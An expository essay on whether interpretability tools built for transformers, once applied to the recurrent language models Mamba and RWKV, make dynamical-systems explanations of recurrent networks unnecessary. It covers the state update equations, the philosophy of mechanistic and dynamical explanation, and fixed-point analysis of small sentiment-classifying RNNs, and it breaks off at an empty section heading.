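# Does the success of circuit-style tools on Mamba and RWKV undercut dynamical explanations of recurrent networks?

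## Recurrent language models and two ways of explaining them

Mamba and RWKV are large language models that work as recurrent neural networks. They process text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and keep a fixed-size memory, the recurrent state, which they update at each token. Most other large language models are transformers, which keep a growing record of earlier tokens. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, developed most of their current tools on transformers. Since 2024, several groups have tried these tools on Mamba and RWKV, and the tools work fairly well. Researchers have explained older recurrent networks differently, by treating them as dynamical systems and studying how their state changes over time. It is an open question whether good results with the transformer tools make dynamical explanations unnecessary, and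 the answer depends a good deal on how Mamba and RWKV work inside.

### A state of fixed size

A recurrent network applies the same rule at every step. It computes a new state from the old state and the current input, hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), and produces an output from hₜ. Anything an early token contributes to a later prediction has to pass through h. A transformer doesn't have this bottleneck because its attention layers compare the current token directly with every earlier one. But it has to store two vectors (a key and a value) for each token in each layer, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, describe the trade-off as one of compression. Attention does not compress the context at all, while a recurrent model does a constant amount of computation per token but is limited by how well its state preserves the relevant information.

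Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory) pass the old state through a nonlinear function, so a computer must work through the steps in order. In Mamba and RWKV, the new state is a linear function of the old one. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) explain in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* that this restriction lets a computer group the steps and evaluate them in parallel during training, which made these models practical at scale.

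### The Mamba update and the block around it

Mamba belongs to the state space models, a family of linear recurrences with roots in control theory. Its core is this pair of equations:

hₜ = Āₜ hₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜ xₜ  and  yₜ = Cₜ hₜ,

where Āₜ = exp(Δₜ A) and B̄ₜ = Δₜ Bₜ.

Here xₜ is a single number, one channel of the input at token t, and hₜ is that channel's short list of numbers. The lists of all the channels together make up the layer's recurrent state. Each decay factor in Āₜ multiplies one entry of the old state, and an entry whose factor is below 1 fades. The product B̄ₜ xₜ is the write, the amount the current token adds. Cₜ is the read-out, the set of weights used to sum the entries into the output yₜ.

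Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, set out where the terms come from. A is a learned constant and always negative. Δₜ, the selection gate, is a linear projection of the current input, passed through a function that keeps it positive, so every decay factor lies between 0 and 1. Bₜ and Cₜ are linear projections of the current input as well. (The full read-out has one more term, a multiple of xₜ that bypasses the state.)

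The selection gate Δₜ appears in both Āₜ and B̄ₜ, so it controls both how much of the old state is kept and how strongly the new input enters. For an entry with A = −1, a Δₜ of 0.1 keeps about 90% of the old value and adds the new input with weight 0.1Bₜ, while a Δₜ of 2 keeps only about 14% and adds the input with weight 2Bₜ. A token with a small gate value therefore barely changes the state, while one with a large value overwrites much of it. Earlier state space models used the same Δ, B and C at every token. Gu and Dao made these parameters depend on the input and called the result selection.

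For the write, Gu and Dao print a more complicated expression for B̄ₜ, known in control engineering as the zero-order hold, but Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Mamba-3* that the released code for Mamba and its successor Mamba-2 uses Δₜ Bₜ. The choice matters only for large gate values. In the example above, the printed expression gives weights of about 0.095 and 0.86, while the code gives 0.1 and 2. Gu and Dao prove that, under the printed version, a single-entry state with A = −1 and B = 1 follows the rule hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ, with gₜ between 0 and 1. This is the gate of classical recurrent networks, except that an LSTM's gates depend on the previous state, while the newer models' gates depend on the input alone, as Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) point out in *Gated Delta Networks*. Mamba-2 also simplifies the decay by grouping channels into heads and using one decay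 factor per head at each token.

The recurrence is only one part of a Mamba layer. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. The layer projects this vector into two wider ones. The first goes through a short convolution, which is a weighted sum over the current token and the three before it with separate weights for each channel, then through a smooth nonlinearity, and then into the recurrence. The second goes through only a nonlinearity and then multiplies the recurrence's output entry by entry, a step called the output gate. A final projection returns the product to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds it there. Only the convolution and the recurrence move information between tokens.

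### RWKV and the delta rule

*RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) introduced the other family. Each RWKV layer has a channel-mixing half, which transforms each token's vector much as the feed-forward part of a transformer does, and a time-mixing half, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Time mixing first blends each token's vector with the previous token's. It uses the blend to compute a key k, a value v and a "receptance" r, which has the role of the query in attention, and then updates the recurrent state.

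The form of that state has changed a great deal between versions. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the updates side by side. The table gives them with column vectors, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.

| Version | Recurrent state | Update at token t |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV-4 | two vectors | sₜ = e^(−w) ⊙ sₜ₋₁ + e^(kₜ) ⊙ vₜ; s′ₜ = e^(−w) ⊙ s′ₜ₋₁ + e^(kₜ) |
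| RWKV-5 | one matrix per head | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ diag(w) + vₜ kₜᵀ |
| RWKV-6 | one matrix per head | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ diag(wₜ) + vₜ kₜᵀ |
| RWKV-7 | one matrix per head | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ (diag(wₜ) − κ̂ₜ (aₜ ⊙ κ̂ₜ)ᵀ) + vₜ k̃ₜᵀ |

In version 4, the layer divides s by s′ to get a weighted average of past values. A token's weight depends on its key and shrinks by the factor e^(−w) at every later step, where w is a constant learned for each channel during training. *Eagle and Finch* (2024) introduced the matrix state. Each token now adds the product vₜ kₜᵀ, a small matrix that associates a value with a key. Multiplying the state by a query vector q returns a sum of the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches q and how far it has faded, so the matrix works like a lookup table whose entries can overlap. Version 6 computes the decay factors from the current token, as Mamba does.

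Decay has a drawback in such a table, since it fades what the state holds under every key. To replace the value under one key and spare the others, a model needs the delta rule, an error-correcting update from 1960. The rule first looks up what the state already holds under the current key, Sₜ₋₁ kₜ, and then moves that value a fraction βₜ of the way towards the new one:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ.

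Yang and colleagues add decay to this and obtain the gated delta rule, which several recent large models use:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ.

Both αₜ and βₜ are computed from the current token and lie between 0 and 1. Gated DeltaNet scales its keys to length 1, so a lookup under kₜ just after the update returns αₜ(1 − βₜ) times the old value plus βₜ times the new one. The step clears the whole table when αₜ is near 0, but when αₜ is near 1 it edits one association and leaves anything stored under keys at right angles to kₜ unchanged. RWKV-7 uses a looser version of this update, in which each channel has its own decay factor and replacement rate (the entries of wₜ and aₜ, respectively). The key κ̂ₜ under which it removes old content can also differ from the key k̃ₜ under which it writes.

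### Depth and time

All of these models can be read in two directions. The diagram shows a two-layer model processing a three-token text. Here r(t, l) is the residual stream at token t after layer l, and h(t, l) is the recurrent state of layer l after token t.

```
                 token 1      token 2      token 3

after layer 2    r(1,2)       r(2,2)       r(3,2)  →  prediction
                   ↑            ↑            ↑
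state, layer 2   h(1,2)   →   h(2,2)   →   h(3,2)
                   ↑            ↑            ↑
after layer 1    r(1,1)       r(2,1)       r(3,1)
                   ↑            ↑            ↑
state, layer 1   h(1,1)   →   h(2,1)   →   h(3,1)
                   ↑            ↑            ↑
embedding        r(1,0)       r(2,0)       r(3,0)
```

The vertical arrows run from layer to layer within one token, and the horizontal arrows run from token to token within one layer. The residual stream also runs vertically, bypassing each layer, since r(t, l) is r(t, l−1) plus whatever layer l adds. A transformer has the same vertical connections, but its attention links each token directly to every earlier one, rather than through a state that evolves from left to right.

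Suppose token 1 is a name and the prediction after token 3 depends on it. Information about the name has to move right twice to reach token 3. It can make both moves in layer 1, both in layer 2, or the first in layer 1 and the second in layer 2. This ignores the convolution, which could also carry the information across so short a text. Reading through depth at token 3 means comparing r(3,0), r(3,1) and r(3,2). If the name can be decoded from r(3,1) but not from r(3,0), then layer 1 brought it to token 3.

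Someone who reads through time follows layer 1 from h(1,1) to h(3,1). By the Mamba equation, token 1 contributes Ā₃ Ā₂ B̄₁ x₁ to the final state, which is one write followed by two rounds of decay. Two different histories can leave the same value in a single entry of that state. A write of size 1 with two decay factors of 0.9 leaves 0.81, and so does a write of size 9 with two factors of 0.3. If all else is equal, the residual stream at token 3 is identical in both cases, so examining it there can't distinguish them. The states at token 2 do differ (0.9 against 2.7), and so do later states. If each history keeps its own decay factor at a fourth token, 0.73 remains in the first case and 0.24 in the second.

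The two directions also affect each other. Layer 2 computes its selection gate at token 3 from r(3,1), so what layer 1's state contributes to r(3,1) helps determine how much layer 2's state keeps. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) accordingly traces information in Mamba across both layers and tokens.

A componential explanation names parts of the network, says what each does and shows how they combine to produce a behaviour. In the example, it might say that layer 1 brings the name to token 3 and layer 2 turns it into a prediction. A circuit is a subset of the parts and connections that researchers claim carries out the task. A dynamical explanation describes how the state changes over time to produce the behaviour. In the example, the name survives because the state entries that hold it have decay factors near 1 during the intervening tokens. Both kinds of explanation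 can be true of the same model.

### The tools and the dynamical terms

Activation patching tests whether an internal value affects the output. The researcher runs the model on two different prompts, replaces a chosen value in one run with its counterpart from the other, and measures how the output changes. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso take the replacement from a corrupted version of the prompt, a variant called resample ablation.

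A lens decodes a middle layer's residual stream into a next-token prediction. The logit lens applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix directly to the residual stream, as if the remaining layers added nothing. The tuned lens first applies a matrix and an offset, which researchers train separately for each layer so that the decoded prediction comes close to the model's final prediction.

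A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal activations, such as whether the correct answer to a question is yes. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in an accessible form, but the model may not use it.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it generates text, to change its behaviour. They usually compute it as the average difference in the residual stream between examples that show the behaviour and examples that do not. Paulo and colleagues compute one from the recurrent state in the same way.

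A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, in the hope that a person can say what each item stands for. An SAE for the residual stream has a dictionary of vectors. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) builds an SAE for what tokens write into the state, and its dictionary items are matrices of the same shape as a write.

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged under a given input. The rule "halve the number and add 1" has a fixed point at 2, and so does the rule "double the number and subtract 2".

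An attractor is a state, or a set of states, towards which nearby states move. The value 2 is an attractor under the halving rule, where a start at 0 leads to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and ever closer to 2. It is not an attractor under the doubling rule, because any other starting value moves away from it. A line attractor is an attractor whose states form a continuous line. For example, if a state has two entries and each step keeps the first and halves the second, every starting point moves towards the line where the second entry is zero. Its position along that line permanently preserves the first entry.

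### Recurrent and hybrid models in 2026

Pure recurrent models are still under active development. Mamba-3, from March 2026, blends the previous token's write into each update and gives the state complex values, so a step can rotate pairs of entries as well as shrink them. This affects state tracking (keeping an exact running value, such as parity, as tokens arrive). Lahoti and colleagues report that, at 1.5 billion parameters, Mamba-3's average benchmark accuracy is 0.6 points above Gated DeltaNet's, and that a variant that does more computation per step is 1.8 points above Gated DeltaNet. The largest RWKV-7 model in the 2025 paper has 2.9 billion parameters. Peng and colleagues found that its average score on English benchmarks was about the same as that of the transformer Qwen2.5-3B (71.5 against 71.4), though it was trained on 5.6 trillion tokens and the transformer on 18 trillion.

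At larger scale, recurrent layers mostly appear in hybrids, which interleave them with attention. According to Yang and colleagues, this is because a fixed-size state makes exact retrieval hard, and some attention, even over a window of roughly the last two thousand tokens, makes up for much of the loss. Lahoti and colleagues cite large hybrids from Kimi, NVIDIA and Tencent that use Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet layers. Young's experiments use Qwen3.5 models with Gated DeltaNet layers, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Most interpretability work on pure recurrent models has used smaller ones. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied a Mamba of 370 million parameters, Paulo and colleagues went up to an RWKV-5 of 7 billion, and Yarden and colleagues used two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion. In a hybrid, information can pass between tokens through the recurrent state or through attention, so an explanation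 of the model's behaviour over time has to establish which of them carried it.

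## The argument from successful transfer, and the reply that it misses the state

Researchers developed activation patching, lenses and sparse autoencoders to find componential explanations. Since these tools also work fairly well on Mamba and RWKV, one might infer that componential explanations suit recurrent models too, and that dynamical ones are no longer needed. The version of this argument below is a reconstruction that combines an older view about why recurrent networks needed dynamical explanation with recent results from the tools.

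1. Researchers favoured dynamical explanations of recurrent networks because the parts of these networks did not seem to have separable jobs.
2. Activation patching, circuit discovery and similar tools work only on networks whose parts do have separable jobs.
3. These tools work on Mamba and RWKV.
4. The parts of Mamba and RWKV therefore have separable jobs, and the reason for favouring dynamical explanations does not apply to them.

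The four steps directly support the cautious conclusion that dynamical analysis is not the only way to understand these models, because they show that there is an alternative. This removes one reason to use dynamical analysis, but it does not give a reason to drop it. To conclude that dynamical analysis is unnecessary for the behaviours studied so far, one would also have to show that the componential accounts leave out nothing that matters to those behaviours. The still stronger conclusion that it does not explain them at all needs the further assumption that a behaviour has only one correct kind of explanation.

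The researchers who applied the tools have claimed much less. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) found that many methods developed for transformers gave insights into Mamba, but some, such as path-dependent attention patching, were harder to transfer because of Mamba's architecture. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso reported "initial evidence" that circuit tools work well for Mamba, and described their own circuit as partially reverse-engineered.

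*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys interpretability research, most of it on transformers. It reports that researchers have adapted steering vectors, tuned lenses, knowledge editing and circuit analysis to other models, including RWKV and Mamba, "with varying success". It also lists questions about recurrent models that earlier transformer studies have not addressed, including how recurrent states store and update information and how to trace causal effects across state updates. Its stronger warning, that many techniques do not directly apply, is about diffusion models, which generate images or text by repeatedly removing noise. These claims are all about whether the tools carry over, and they leave open whether the tools make dynamical analysis redundant.

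### How far the premises hold

The history only partly supports Premise 1. As Barez and colleagues recount, Elman analysed a small recurrent network through time in 1991, following its hidden state as it read a sentence word by word. But other groups in the 1990s extracted finite-state automata (machines that move between a limited number of discrete states) from recurrent networks. Around 2015, researchers who inspected single neurons in recurrent networks found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Researchers were therefore finding parts with recognisable jobs well before Mamba existed, and they did not take this to settle how the networks work over time. If a neuron tracks an open bracket, we can still ask why its value stays the same until the bracket closes, and a line attractor is one possible answer.

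The view that the parts of a dynamical system are hard to separate owes much to the philosopher Tim van Gelder. His article *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) used the example of the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise and close a valve, which reduces the steam and slows the engine. The reverse happens when the engine slows down. Arm angle and engine speed influence each other continuously. Van Gelder argued that any division of this process into distinct operations is arbitrary, and that calling the arm angle a representation of the speed is misleading. He thought the mathematics of dynamical systems described the governor better.

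Mamba differs from the governor in just the respects that mattered to van Gelder. It works in discrete steps, one per token. Lower layers affect higher ones, but the reverse happens only when the model reads back text it has generated. Within a layer, once the current token has fixed the decay factors and the writes, the old value of one entry of the recurrent state has no effect on the new value of another. In an LSTM, the old value of any unit can affect the new value of every other unit.

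The tools may work on Mamba partly because its recurrence is simple. If so, their success there would be weak evidence about LSTMs, or about the small networks on which researchers developed dynamical analysis. It may not even extend to every recent model, because the delta rule in RWKV-7 and Gated DeltaNet mixes entries of the state at each step, and Mamba-3 rotates pairs of entries into each other.

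Premise 2 is also too strong. Patching can succeed on a network whose parts have no separable jobs, provided the researcher replaces enough of it. Swapping every layer's whole recurrent state at one token, along with the few recent inputs that the convolutions still hold, replaces everything the model carries forward from the earlier text. The output will then follow the new text even if no part of the state has a separable job. Sharma and colleagues similarly note that restoring the late-layer residual stream at the last token naturally has a large effect, since it restores most of the computation. A patching result is evidence of separable jobs only when the replaced part is small and replacing other parts of similar size has much less effect.

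Even then, the result supports a limited claim. Barez and colleagues distinguish between showing that an intervention changes a behaviour and identifying the mechanism behind it, and they regard the first as much weaker. The argument is easier to defend if premise 2 is that success with small, specific interventions is some evidence of separable jobs in the model and task at hand. Its conclusion then applies only to that model and task.

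### What the reply adds

A defender of dynamical explanation can accept that the tools find real parts and still object that they leave out the recurrent state. On this view, the tools read only the residual stream, and the tasks are so short that almost any memory mechanism could handle them. The defender can also argue that an intervention at one point may change the output without showing how the network kept the information until then.

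The complaint about the residual stream accurately describes most of the work, but there are exceptions. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the recurrent state as well as the inputs and outputs of layers. Paulo and colleagues used state-based steering vectors, and Young used autoencoders for writes to the state. It would be more accurate to say that researchers have looked at the state less often than at the residual stream, and have seldom asked why the state's contents last.

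The length of the tasks is a more serious matter. In one of Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's prompts, the first name comes 16 tokens before the last token. The table gives the share of a write that remains in a state entry after different numbers of tokens, if the decay factor is constant.

| Decay factor per token | After 16 tokens | After 200 tokens | After 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 44% | 0.004% | practically nothing |
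| 0.99 | 85% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 82% | 37% |

After 16 tokens, all three entries still hold a good part of what the model wrote, and a later layer could use any of them. A study of prompts this short could find the same circuit in three models that would behave very differently on a page of text. The numbers are only illustrative, because real decay factors vary from token to token, and this variation makes it even harder to predict behavior on a long prompt from a short one.

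The remaining objection is that successful patching doesn't show how information persists in the state. If patching one layer's state at each token between a name and the prediction changes the output every time, the state carried something relevant at every step. The layer may have written the name once and kept it because the decay factors stayed near 1. Or the name may have faded quickly, and the layer may have rewritten it at later tokens from a copy that another layer supplied. Patching would change the output in either case. Inserting a long stretch of text that prompts no new writes would distinguish the two, as would blocking the later writes while leaving the first one alone.

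In Mamba, a patch to the residual stream can also change the selection gates of every layer above it, so a change in the output could come from the information in the patched vector or from what the changed gates did to memories already in the state. Barez and colleagues describe a similar problem in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token's vector to a few of many small subnetworks. Patching one layer can change which subnetworks later layers select, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the patched value from the effect of the changed route.

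### The recurrence as a causal graph

Part of this has a good answer. The recurrence, written out token by token, is an ordinary causal graph, with a node for the state after each token and an arrow from each state to the next, weighted by the decay factor. Componential explanations already deal with weighted connections between layers, so it is not obvious why connections between tokens need a different kind of explanation.

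For Mamba the answer is especially strong, because the arithmetic is simple once the gates are known. As in the earlier three-token example, a token's contribution to a later state is its write times the weight of every arrow along the way. A researcher can multiply the weights in advance and draw a single arrow from the earlier token to the later one. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf do something similar in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, extracting attention matrices from Mamba. The state no longer appears in such a picture, and the model looks much like a transformer.

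This shows that recurrent models are not beyond explanation in terms of their components just because their state changes over time. Defenders of dynamical explanation should concede this, and also that every fact about how the state changed on a given text is somewhere in the graph for that text.

The graph doesn't provide a compact account that holds for other texts. A graph of a 20-token prompt has 19 arrows between successive states in each layer, and a 2,000-token text needs 1,999. The weights also differ from text to text, because the gates depend on the tokens. To say anything about the longer text, a researcher needs a general statement, for example that ordinary words leave the decay factors of these entries above 0.999 and that a full stop lowers them to 0.5. The researcher can then predict roughly how long a name will stay in the state, and that a full stop will shorten that time.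 This statement refers to edge weights, as it should according to the counter-reply. It also counts as dynamical, because it describes timescales and explains the behavior by how the state changes under different inputs.

Some dynamical claims involve more than adding up weights along a path. The claim that a state is an attractor covers a range of nearby states, and a single patched run tests only one of them. A researcher could test many by changing the state in different directions and checking whether the changes shrink, but would be using the concept of an attractor to decide which runs to make and how to interpret them together. So the counter-reply refutes the view that componential and dynamical explanations concern different facts, but it doesn't show that a list of parts and connections makes dynamical concepts unnecessary.

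### What philosophers have asked of explanations

Philosophers of cognitive science have had a similar dispute about brains. *After the Philosophy of Mind* (Chemero and Silberstein, 2008) describes a debate over whether explanation in cognitive science and neuroscience should be reductionist-mechanistic, interlevel mechanistic or dynamical. A mechanistic explanation in this sense is much the same as a componential one. According to the transfer argument, the success of mechanistic explanation counts against dynamical explanation. That would follow only if the two were rival explanations of the same thing.

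Some advocates of the dynamical approach thought that a system could not be both computational and dynamical. Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, quotes van Gelder and Port as calling dynamical and computational systems "fundamentally different kinds of systems". Anyone who accepts this could take evidence of computation in Mamba as evidence against a dynamical account. The conclusion that dynamical analysis explains nothing therefore rests on an assumption that came from advocates of dynamical analysis. But the assumption fails for Mamba, because its published update equation is a dynamical system, whatever else the trained model may be doing.

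van Gelder (1998), in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, separated two claims that help here. One is that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, and the other is that people can understand them in dynamical terms. For Mamba and RWKV, the first is true by design and has no bearing on the dispute. A defender of dynamical explanation has to establish something like the second, by showing that fixed points, timescales or trajectories help to explain what the models do. Printing the recurrence doesn't accomplish that.

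Kaplan and Craver argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011) that the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or other features of the mechanism, and that the mathematical relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those features. Their targets include the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model, which describes how people move two fingers in rhythm. It uses the relative phase of the fingers to predict when one pattern of movement will switch to another. In their view, the model describes the switch but does not explain it, because it does not identify the parts that produce the switch.

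A dynamical account of Mamba can meet Kaplan and Craver's standard more easily than a model of finger movements can. Each entry of the recurrent state is a number that the program stores, and each decay factor is a number that it computes and multiplies in, so an account in these terms names parts of the mechanism and the causal relations between them. But if a researcher reduces thousands of entries to two directions and finds an attractor in the resulting plane, the standard also requires evidence that the model's later computations depend on those directions. Without that evidence, the plane may summarize the activity but play no part in producing the output.

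Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, argues that some dynamical explanations describe the parts and activities of a mechanism, while others, including the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model, place a behaviour under a general law. An explanation of Mamba by decay factors would be mechanistic. This makes the contrast in the transfer argument less sharp, because finding identifiable parts in a model does not remove the case for describing how those parts change.

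In *Dynamic Mechanistic Explanation* (2010), Bechtel and Abrahamsen combine mechanistic and dynamical explanation. Their main example is the body's daily clock. Biologists first identified genes and proteins that regulate one another in feedback loops. The list of parts did not show whether the loops would keep oscillating or settle down, so researchers wrote equations for the loops and simulated them. Something comparable seems possible for Mamba. Patching could identify the layer and the entries that hold a name, and measurements of their decay could then show how long they hold it. The success of patching would help the dynamical work by showing where to measure. This philosophical account fits the case best, though whether a given behaviour needs the second step is an empirical matter, and a name that has to last for only five tokens may need no account of timescales.

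*Information Processing and Dynamics in Minimally Cognitive Agents* (2015) is also a direct precedent, in an artificial network. Beer and Williams evolved simulated agents to compare the sizes of two falling objects. An agent watched one object fall, and later had to catch or avoid a second one depending on which was larger. They used information theory to track how information about the two sizes was spread across the agent's neurons over time. They then analysed the same network dynamically, by working out where it would settle if its sensory input at each moment were held fixed. Early in the second object's fall, all the trajectories headed towards one attractor. As the input changed, the network came to have two attractors, one for catching and one for avoiding, and the trajectories separated.

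Beer and Williams regarded the analyses as complementary. The information analysis shows, much as a probe might, that certain neurons still carry the first object's size when the second appears. The dynamical analysis shows how that remembered size leads to different actions. So even in a very simple agent, the success of one analysis did not make the other redundant. The example is a limited guide to language models, because these agents did one task with very few neurons and nobody can map the attractors of a large Mamba as exhaustively. But one can also hold the input fixed for a moment in Mamba, since the current token sets the decay and the write.

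### Four tests for the evidence

Showing that patching works on another short task would add little to the argument. Testing the stronger conclusions requires evidence that distinguishes an account that includes the state's behaviour over time from one that leaves it out. Four questions help with this, and they apply to both componential and dynamical accounts.

1. Does the account predict behaviour over long spans? An account based on 20-token prompts should say what will happen at 200 or 2,000 tokens, and preferably what kind of intervening text will make the model fail. It is easy to fit a story about memory to a case where the memory survived. A prediction of the length at which it fails carries more weight, especially if the researcher makes it before running the longer texts.

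2. Does the researcher intervene on the state? Changing the state, while keeping the rest of the run as it was, shows whether the model uses what a probe can read there. A claim about persistence needs something more, such as an intervention on the decay factor or on later writes, because only these separate a memory that lasts from one that the model keeps renewing.

3. Does the account need a dynamical quantity to work? One can remove the decay factors, timescales or fixed points from an explanation and check whether it still predicts the same results. If the predictions stay as good, the dynamical vocabulary was decoration. A componential account that predicts behaviour over long texts and under interventions on the state, without using any such quantity, would be real evidence that dynamical analysis is unnecessary for that behaviour. It still wouldn't show that a correct dynamical account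 of the same behaviour explains nothing.

4. Does the account hold beyond the task studied? Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit may pass on carefully chosen test cases and yet compute differently on other inputs that call for the same behaviour. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso name two other tasks, completing the documentation of computer code and comparing numbers, as future work. The same caution applies to an attractor that a researcher finds with one set of prompts. For either kind of account, a fair trial would include new wording, different filler text and at least one other task that needs the same kind of memory.

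## Dynamical analysis of small recurrent networks

Dynamical analysis has worked best on small recurrent networks with one layer and one task. For some of these networks, researchers can say where the state stores a memory, what changes it and roughly how long it lasts. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) introduced the usual method, which later studies applied to networks that classify text.

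### Finding fixed points and measuring memory

The update hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) of a trained network can involve hundreds of numbers and is usually nonlinear, so there is rarely a formula for its fixed points. The method finds them numerically. It holds the input constant, usually at zero, and measures how far one update would move the state:

q(h) = ½ |F(h) − h|².

(Sussillo and Barak worked in continuous time, where the state's rate of change replaces F(h) − h.) The value of q is zero at a fixed point and small wherever the state barely moves. The researcher collects states that the network visits during its task and uses an optimiser to adjust each one until q is as small as possible. This can find attractors, fixed points that the state moves away from, and slow points, where q is small but not zero. Running the network until it settles is simpler but finds only attractors. Slow points matter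 because they can hold a memory for as long as the task requires.

The next step is to approximate the update near each of these points by a linear one. Close to a fixed point h*, the displacement Δh = h − h* follows

Δhₜ ≈ J Δhₜ₋₁ + K xₜ,

where J contains the derivatives of F with respect to the state and K those with respect to the input. J has certain directions, its eigenvectors, along which each update only multiplies the displacement by a number λ, the eigenvalue. (Complex eigenvalues describe rotation as well.) The displacement shrinks if |λ| is below 1 and grows if |λ| is above 1. A fixed point where every direction shrinks is an attractor, and one where some directions shrink and others grow is a saddle.

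When |λ| is below 1, a displacement shrinks to |λ|ᵗ of its size after t steps. Writing this as e^(−t/τ) gives the time constant

τ = −1 / ln|λ|,

the number of steps after which about 37% remains. For λ = 0.9, ln λ is −0.105 and τ is 9.5 steps. For λ = 0.99, ln λ is −0.01005 and τ is 99.5 steps.

A network whose state is a single number shows how dynamical analysis explains memory. Suppose hₜ = tanh(1.5 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), where tanh squeezes its argument into the range from −1 to 1. Without input, the fixed points are 0, 0.86 and −0.86. The derivative is 1.5 at 0, so the state moves away from there, and 0.39 at the other two, which are attractors. The network can therefore store one bit, with the unstable point at 0 as the threshold for switching between the attractors. From 0.86, an input of −1 moves the state to 0.28, and it then climbs back to 0.86. An input of −2 instead moves it to −0.61, and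 it then continues to −0.86.

Sussillo and Barak found a similar arrangement in a network of 1,000 units trained to remember three bits, each set by a brief input pulse. A search from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and 16 were saddles with one unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. As the researchers gradually increased the size of a pulse, the network's state moved closer to a saddle and finally crossed into the next memory. The network learned this arrangement in training, without the researchers designing it.

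### Sentiment as a position on a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained three gated architectures (the LSTM, the GRU and the update-gate RNN) and a plain recurrent network without gates. The data were film reviews from IMDB, business reviews from Yelp and single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

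The main example is an LSTM trained to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews. The activity of its individual units looked inscrutable, but two or three directions captured about 90% of the variance in its state. A search found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve. The main direction of the curve matched the weights of the read-out, the final linear layer that turns the state into a sentiment prediction. At these points, displacements in most directions faded within a few tokens. The slowest direction ran along the curve and had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of about 100. The average review was about 175 words long, so only a few directions could carry information from its beginning to its end. One would expect these features of an approximate line attractor.

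The linear approximation also describes what each word does. The effect of a word x on the state k steps later is

Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐ · K x).

The sum runs over the eigenvalues of J. The term ℓₐ · K x is a number that measures how strongly the word excites direction a, rₐ is the direction the state then moves, and λₐᵏ is the share of that movement that remains after k steps. In the slowest direction λ is close to 1, so a word's effect hardly depends on when it came. Words such as "amazing" push the state towards one end of the line, words such as "horrible" push it towards the other, and neutral words barely move it. In effect, the network keeps a running balance of positive and negative words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same mechanism in nearly every combination of architecture and dataset, though the plain network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

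The linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM it approximates. Its prediction of the next state was off by around 10% over a single step, and these errors accumulated over a whole document. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so linear accumulation is nearly enough for the task, but the linearised network can't replace the LSTM. The evidence for the line attractor comes from the position of the fixed points, the time constants and the effects of words.

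The task was also easy for this kind of explanation. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, was 93.4% accurate on Yelp, against 95.1% for the LSTM and 95.8% for the GRU. On IMDB it was more accurate than all four recurrent networks. A mechanism that only adds up words can't explain the gated networks' advantage on Yelp. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) looked for what does in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*. When they shuffled the words of the test reviews, the accuracy of their best network, a GRU, fell by about 4%, almost to the level of the bag-of-words model.

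Maheswaranathan and Sussillo traced the difference to words such as "not" and "extremely", which push the state off the line and temporarily change the effect of the words that follow. For example, "good" after "not" moves the state in the negative direction. The state returns to the line over 5 to 10 tokens. Two directions accounted for 96% of the variation in these deflections, but they were not among the top two directions of the network's overall activity. The researchers found them by looking for words that changed the network's response to later words. Adding these effects to bag-of-words models recovered more than 90% of the recurrent network's advantage. This is stronger evidence than the linearised LSTM provides, because the extended models do the task by themselves.

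### More classes and other shapes

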